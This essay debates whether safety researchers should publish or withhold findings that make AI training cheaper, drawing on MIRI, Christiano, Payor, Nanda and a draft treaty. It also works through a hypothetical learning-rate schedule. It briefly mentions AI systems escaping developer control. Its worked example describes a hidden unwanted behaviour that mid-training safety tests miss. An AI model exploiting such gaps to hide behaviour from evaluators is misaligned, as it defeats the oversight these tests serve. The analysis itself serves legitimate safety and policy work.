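Critics of concentrated power would dispute the assumption that the leader is as safe as anyone else. A company with a large private advantage may face less pressure from competitors and customers, and can use its early profits to strengthen its position. It may also use its models to find further efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that companies' incentives may not always favour reducing the most severe risks, and want governments to scrutinise the largest developers. Secrecy makes such scrutiny harder, because outsiders who don't know a company's methods can't easily estimate what its compute can achieve.

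The two positions partly reflect different fears. Withholding an efficiency finding is a reasonable way to keep an AI system that can design biological weapons out of many hands, provided that the leading developer guards its own model. It offers much less protection against an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because the leading developer is likely to build such a system first. If that developer uses the finding to get there sooner, withholding it from others protects nobody from that danger. Withholding also keeps a capability from smaller actors only while they have no other way to get it.

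### Released weights and distillation

Developers can also use models they did not train, which the basic model leaves out. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use or modify it without paying for the original training run. If the large developer in the example releases the weights of a model with the dangerous capability, the other two have that capability the same day, even if the training method is still secret. If it keeps its model closed, a competitor may release a comparable open model within months, because open models have not been far behind closed ones.

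A downloaded model also saves compute for developers who want to train it further. Tucker and colleagues model some efficiency gains as adding a fixed amount to everyone's data instead of multiplying it. Released weights can be treated similarly, as a fixed amount added to everyone's compute. If a released model is worth 10²⁵ FLOP of training to whoever builds on it, the small developer's effective compute rises 11-fold, the middle one's 2.7-fold and the large one's by only 10%. Some of the original training may be useless for the new purpose, which would make the savings smaller.

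Distillation can provide a similar shortcut. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If the dangerous capability could be distilled at the same rate, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough, less than a third of the small developer's budget. However, DistilBERT is an early and fairly simple model, and a capability that depends on long chains of reasoning may not transfer as well.

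Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs. A company that sells access to its model can monitor customers and block those who seem to be copying it, which it can't do once it has released the weights. To keep a capability from actors with little compute, a developer would therefore have to protect the model as well as its training method.

### Rules based on training compute

Compute thresholds in regulation are based on how many operations a developer performs, regardless of how much those operations achieve. A developer with a budget of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a finding that doubles training efficiency (m = 2) can therefore train a model that would previously have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

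If the finding is public, regulators can account for it by lowering the compute threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, they would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ FLOP within two years to keep covering models of the same capability. The lower threshold would also apply to more developers. If the finding is secret, regulators may not know that they need to lower the threshold, although fewer developers can use the finding to stay below it.

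If efficiency progress depends on scale, a strict cap on training compute would stay effective for longer, because nobody could use the gains that appear only above it. Forethought raises this point about the draft treaty discussed earlier, whose case for restricting research assumes threefold yearly progress. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a given model would take about seven years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, compared with a little over four at the threefold rate. Most of this slower progress came from one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

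The estimate leaves out distillation and improvements after pre-training, both of which could weaken a cap. At MIRI's 20-fold rate for catch-up progress, which includes distillation, the same fall would take only about 18 months. A regulator who relied on the slower estimate would also have to prevent developers under the cap from learning from existing stronger models.

Pilz and colleagues think that, even without a cap, monitoring the largest computing clusters can address the most severe risks for a time, because the developers who use them are likely to reach new capabilities first.

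## What does withholding cost safety research, and what are the alternatives?

When MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, it listed five ways secrecy would make its work harder. It expected more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, because sharing less would give it fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would no longer speed up other researchers' work by sharing results as they came. Visitors and scholars at other institutions would give less useful feedback. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support. Keeping research private would also take effort and strain relations with other people.

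MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard on recruitment, wasn't very worried about failing to help outsiders, and thought it would probably experience the other drawbacks in full. It still believed the policy would speed up its own research overall.

MIRI saw little need to worry about helping outsiders because it thought they had little use for its half-finished ideas. That reason doesn't apply to an experimental result about how networks learn, which researchers elsewhere can use right away. But MIRI was withholding most of its output. A group that publishes ten papers and withholds one training schedule can still show its work to recruits and donors. It mainly loses feedback on the schedule and has to keep it secret. The drawbacks grow quickly if the group can't discuss the rest of its work without revealing the schedule.

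Secrecy can also put off people who haven't joined the field yet. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected outsiders to think badly of a field that became secretive. An academic with students at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit mathematicians, physicists and machine-learning researchers aggressively, arguing that they were going to publish something anyway and it might as well be interpretability. Such researchers have little reason to join a field that asks them not to publish.

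A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* worried that if the researchers who take the risks seriously withhold their findings, the fastest-developing systems will come from teams that share freely and expect alignment to happen by default.

### Tools that improve through use

Another commenter on that post, 1a3orn, thought people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they picture interpretability as theory. If one big insight will solve the problem, a closed group can look for it without losing much. But interpretability also produces software, and 1a3orn argued that technology becomes good because people use it. Cars and guns improved through thousands of small changes. Deep-learning libraries improved the same way, as thousands of people complained, corrected the documentation, added options and rewrote whole parts.

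If each useful change makes a tool 10% better and builds on the last, ten changes make it 2.6 times as good, and thirty make it 17 times as good. A closed team of five will probably make fewer changes than a few thousand users, and it will miss problems that only come up in other people's work. This is why 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in exchange for libraries that let everyone look inside their models. 1a3orn added that this picture might be wrong, and that real research mixes insight with tool-building.

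The argument is strong for software that inspects finished models, but it's a poor reason to release a training recipe, because the same tinkering would make the recipe faster. Software for studying training falls in between. Investigating how the learning rate affects a model's behaviour requires training models under many different schedules, and anyone who can run software that does this can also use it to search for a faster schedule.

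### Fewer checks, more worry

Withholding a result also prevents independent tests like those that found Muon's advantage to be smaller than first reported. If a withheld paper contains a mistaken safety claim, the few people who know about the paper may build on the mistake.

People who control publication can hide results for other reasons. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a claim from the *Financial Times* article on DeepMind's publication rules. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outsiders trying to judge the safety of those models would want to see both kinds of work. DeepMind's motive was commercial, but a safety organisation might also be tempted to call an embarrassing result an infohazard.

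Outside oversight can make up for some of this. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested models for dangerous abilities and thought that publishing its methods in full could help people develop those abilities. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that the group wanted a committee to help it handle such risks responsibly and hold it accountable if it failed. A committee can ask whether a group is being careful, but it's much less likely than a few hundred readers to notice a badly tuned baseline.

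Neel Nanda was concerned about newcomers. He often saw people working alone, without a mentor, who were very stressed that their work might advance AI capabilities. He thought an unmentored first project would probably not produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities, and that beginners should concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work. His general advice was to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to the understanding of models. He thought worrying about anything less direct would paralyse people.

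Nanda is relaxed about indirect effects, but a faster training schedule would directly help people working on capabilities, so that view doesn't settle how to handle one. It does suggest that reviewing every idea that might conceivably speed up AI will mostly frighten people whose work is harmless.

### Replies from those who favour closure

James Payor thought researchers overestimate the benefits of publishing compared with keeping work inside a local group. He thought people were publishing too much and that the effect looked "plausibly terrible with little upside", although he admitted that not much had happened yet in either direction. He admired the line of research on Transformer circuits that includes the induction heads paper, but expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful.

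Another commenter was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit in publishing, arguing that excellent published work interests many other researchers, some of whom go on to produce excellent safety research. Payor answered that it also interests people who want better architectures, such as Hyena's designers. He expected this effect to outweigh the benefit, because improving models seems easier than understanding them and attracts far more people and money. He preferred invitation-only workshops.

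Payor also argued against the hope that better tools will make models easier to understand. He said that researchers repeatedly come to understand current networks a little better, and then somebody uses that understanding to build a larger and more complicated network, so understanding never catches up. He acknowledged that his examples weren't great.

The record so far may also be a poor guide to the future. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* relayed a suggestion that trial and error will become too expensive as models grow, and that developers may then turn to interpretability for ideas. Soares accepted in the post that publishing could in principle both bring powerful AI closer and improve humanity's chances. He suspected that it doesn't do both in practice, but gave no evidence.

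The H3 and Hyena architectures support Payor's claim that capabilities researchers read safety papers, though neither displaced the Transformer. The growth of deep-learning libraries supports 1a3orn's claim that wide use improves tools, though they serve capabilities research at least as much as safety research. For a training-efficiency finding, Payor's argument is stronger about the recipe itself, because developers can use it immediately while safety researchers gain only cheaper experiments. 1a3orn is more convincing about the software and explanations that often come with the recipe.

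### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) defends openness in more detail. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped start ARC Evals, was writing about what existing models can and can't do. He wanted researchers to share test tasks, results, and accounts of where agents fail (agents here are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks). He estimated that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the faster progress it would cause, though he called this a wild guess.

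Several of his reasons count against sharing a training method. He thought information about capabilities mostly helps people outside the field, because model builders already have a good feel for their models. A training recipe is useful mainly to model builders. He also thought recent progress had come mostly from larger scale and better efficiency, not from detailed knowledge of what models can do. If so, publishing an efficiency finding contributes to one of the main causes of AI progress, while publishing test results does little to speed it up. A reader of the post made the same distinction, calling test results good to share and techniques for training base models bad to share.

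But part of Christiano's argument concerns the speed of AI progress in general. He thought that accelerating progress now can slow it later, because developers use up easy improvements that they would otherwise have made when more money was available. He guessed that a day of acceleration from better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and found estimates from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful as it is now.

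These guesses fit into a short formula. If a day of acceleration gives back r days later, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, then the net benefit of the acceleration, in present days, is

r · v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, this is zero, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm. Christiano thought the effect mattered less for improving the efficiency of language models than for agents. If r were only 0.2, a finding that accelerated AI by 13 days would cause a loss equivalent to about 8 present days.

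However, rediscovery could raise r. In the simple model of delay, publication brings forward only the systems that developers build before rediscovery. Safety researchers therefore lose 13 days before those systems and gain 13 days between them and the later ones, so r equals 1. If the days gained are worth twice as much as the days lost, publishing is better on balance. If dangerous systems arrive before anyone rediscovers the finding, researchers don't regain the lost days.

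Christiano did not recommend deliberately speeding up AI, even through agents, where he thought the effect might be positive. He also said his post was not a complete or convincing argument. The 5-to-10 ratio is therefore weak support for publishing test results and no support for publishing optimisers.

### Choosing different questions

Nanda thought the choice of research matters more than the rules for publishing it. If publishing a result would do harm, he thought, the researcher should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit. He particularly wanted interpretability researchers to keep gaining status for understanding models, and feared they would come to gain it for improving them. Stephen Casper similarly thought that work too risky to publish is often best not done at all, because others may misuse or copy it.

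Safety researchers could instead choose questions that seem unlikely to produce training-efficiency findings, which would leave them with no such findings to guard or leak. For example, they could study how a finished model represents a false statement instead of how quickly it learned to do so. But it's hard to predict which questions will lead to a speed-up, and researchers studying training dynamics may find one while looking for something else.

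Lucius Bushnaq doubted that safe questions exist. He compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs. He thought insights that help people control a network nearly always help them improve it too, and that any exceptions become clear only years later. If he is right, choosing safer questions means choosing less useful ones. MIRI's researchers reported something similar, having noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous.

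### Leaving out the recipe

ARC Evals tried partial publication in the summer of 2023, when it described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It left out the transcripts, the specifics of the agents it had built, and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Policymakers could still learn roughly what the models could do. Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more.

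Readers may also try to work out the omitted details. By 1 September, a month after the report came out, someone had written a forum post about reproducing it. People who do this are often trying to check the work, which science needs, but their reconstruction may make the missing details public.

Partial publication works better when the safety result and the speed-up come from different parts of a project. If a team finds a fault in a safety test while using models trained with a faster optimiser, it can repeat the experiment with AdamW and publish those results. This takes some extra compute but leaves out nothing a reader needs. If the fault and the speed-up have the same explanation, the team can't withhold the training method without also withholding the explanation of the fault.

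### A delay with an end date

A fixed delay is easier to administer than secrecy that lasts until somebody decides to end it. Nobody has to prove that a result is harmless, and no single person can block its release. Junior researchers also know when they can show their work to an employer.

DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is less predictable than that, because its end doesn't guarantee a release. Researchers there often also have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Six months may also suit a product cycle better than it suits safety.

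The best length for an embargo depends on how long others would take to rediscover the finding, which varies a great deal. Christiano noted that people outside OpenAI independently came up with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. A six-month embargo on that idea would have lasted at least four months too long. A group could avoid this by promising to publish after six months or when somebody else publishes the same finding, whichever comes first.

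### Restrictions set by governments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would replace voluntary restraint with law. Article 8 covers research into training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to build general-purpose systems approaching superintelligence. It also covers research into spreading training over many small sites and into improving AI chips and their manufacture. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

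An international technical body would sort the restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the body's review. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. A division with a representative from each member country would set the boundaries and could move them as the field changed.

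Under the treaty, each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A safety researcher who stumbled on a much faster training method would then no longer have to decide alone what to do with it, but she could not publish it and perhaps could not study it further.

It is unclear whether she would have to report a small gain. A 10% saving is hardly dramatic, so the text of the article seems to allow it. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. They have a reason to want this, since many small gains add up to a large one. Taken literally, their wording would put much of the study of training dynamics under government control.

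The treaty would also affect safety researchers' experiments. In training runs large enough to need approval, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, and would treat a novel method as evidence of restricted research. A researcher who tried an unusual learning-rate schedule at that scale, to see how it affected a model's honesty, could come under suspicion. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions that the technical body could authorise special training runs for narrow safety purposes, which would help if it did so quickly.

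Scher and colleagues point to several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain nuclear information secret as soon as someone creates it, even in a private company. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A 1951 law also lets US agencies forbid inventors to disclose or use their own inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents.

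Scientists have occasionally agreed to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But dangerous experiments are easier to define in advance than dangerous explanations of how neural networks learn.

None of this is available to a researcher who has to decide now. MIRI describes a path to adoption in which the United States and China would first track chips and research at home and exchange limited information. They would then open secure channels between officials and announce large training runs to each other in advance. Restrictions on research would come only after that, once they had tested ways to verify them.

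### A schedule that saves 10%

Suppose researchers study how the learning rate affects the results of safety tests. They train small models to have a hidden unwanted behavior, and find that it seems to disappear while the learning rate is high, because the large updates add noise that masks it, and returns once the rate falls. A developer who tests a model midway through training could therefore approve a model that misbehaves once training is finished. The same analysis shows that the standard schedule keeps the rate high for longer than necessary, and that lowering it sooner saves 10% of the compute.

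A 10% saving means m is about 1.11. With g = 15, keeping the schedule secret could delay a frontier developer by at most 14 days, compared with 13 days for m = 1.1. For a developer with a fixed budget and g = 3, the limit is 35 days.

| Choice | What is gained | What is lost | Which unknown decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Every developer can correct its tests, and outsiders can check both results | Up to 14 days at the frontier, or 35 on a fixed budget | Whether the saving holds in large models and is new to frontier developers |
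| Publish the warning without the schedule | Developers can correct their tests at once | Outsiders cannot check the full explanation | Whether readers who repeat the experiment will find the schedule |
| Delay the whole paper six months | Up to 14 days for systems due within that time | Six months of better tests and follow-up research | How soon dangerous systems or rediscovery will come |
| Share the paper with a trusted group | A test on larger models without public release | Everyone outside the group keeps relying on a faulty test | Whether members will act on the warning without using the schedule |

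If the group publishes everything, it can lose at most 14 days at the frontier. If there is a 50% chance that the saving disappears in large models and, independently, a 50% chance that frontier developers already have the schedule, the expected loss is at most 3.5 days.

The group can warn developers to test the model again after the learning rate has come down, and can support the warning with experiments on the standard schedule without mentioning any other. The explanation, that noise masks the habit, is harder to release safely because anyone who wants to check it will vary the point at which the rate falls and will see the efficiency gain in the loss curve. Omitting the explanation keeps the more efficient schedule secret for longer, but developers may ignore a warning given without a reason, or fail to see that it also applies to a test they designed themselves.

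Let D be the value of one more day before a dangerous system arrives, and W the value of having the warning public one day sooner. The six-month delay loses 183 W and gains at most 14 D, so it is worthwhile only if D is more than about 13 times W. That may well be true, because an extra day helps every line of safety research, while the warning improves only one kind of test.

However, the delay does not help if a dangerous system arrives after publication. If there is a 5% chance of one arriving within the six months, the expected gain falls to 0.7 days, and D has to be about 260 times W to justify the delay. Rediscovery after two months would make the delay even harder to justify. The calculation leaves out any further efficiency research that early publication would encourage, and including it would favour waiting somewhat.

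Trusted sharing would let the group find out whether the saving is real. An engineer with access to more compute could try the schedule on a model with several billion parameters, and if the saving disappeared, the group would have no reason to withhold the schedule. But if the engineer's employer adopted it, frontier models would improve as fast as if the group had published, and smaller developers would not get the saving or the warning.

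For a gain this small, the group should publish the warning immediately. Whether it should include the explanation is less clear. The group could ask a trusted engineer to test the schedule over the next few weeks. It could publish the rest if the saving is negligible at scale or someone else publishes it, and otherwise by a date set in advance. The case for releasing the explanation early grows stronger the longer developers doubt the warning.

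A larger gain would change the answer. If the schedule halved the compute, secrecy could delay a frontier developer by up to 93 days. If a dangerous system were certain to become possible within the six months, waiting would be worthwhile even if D were only twice W. The group would have good reason to withhold the explanation until it knew whether the gain held in large models, though it could still tell developers when to run their tests.
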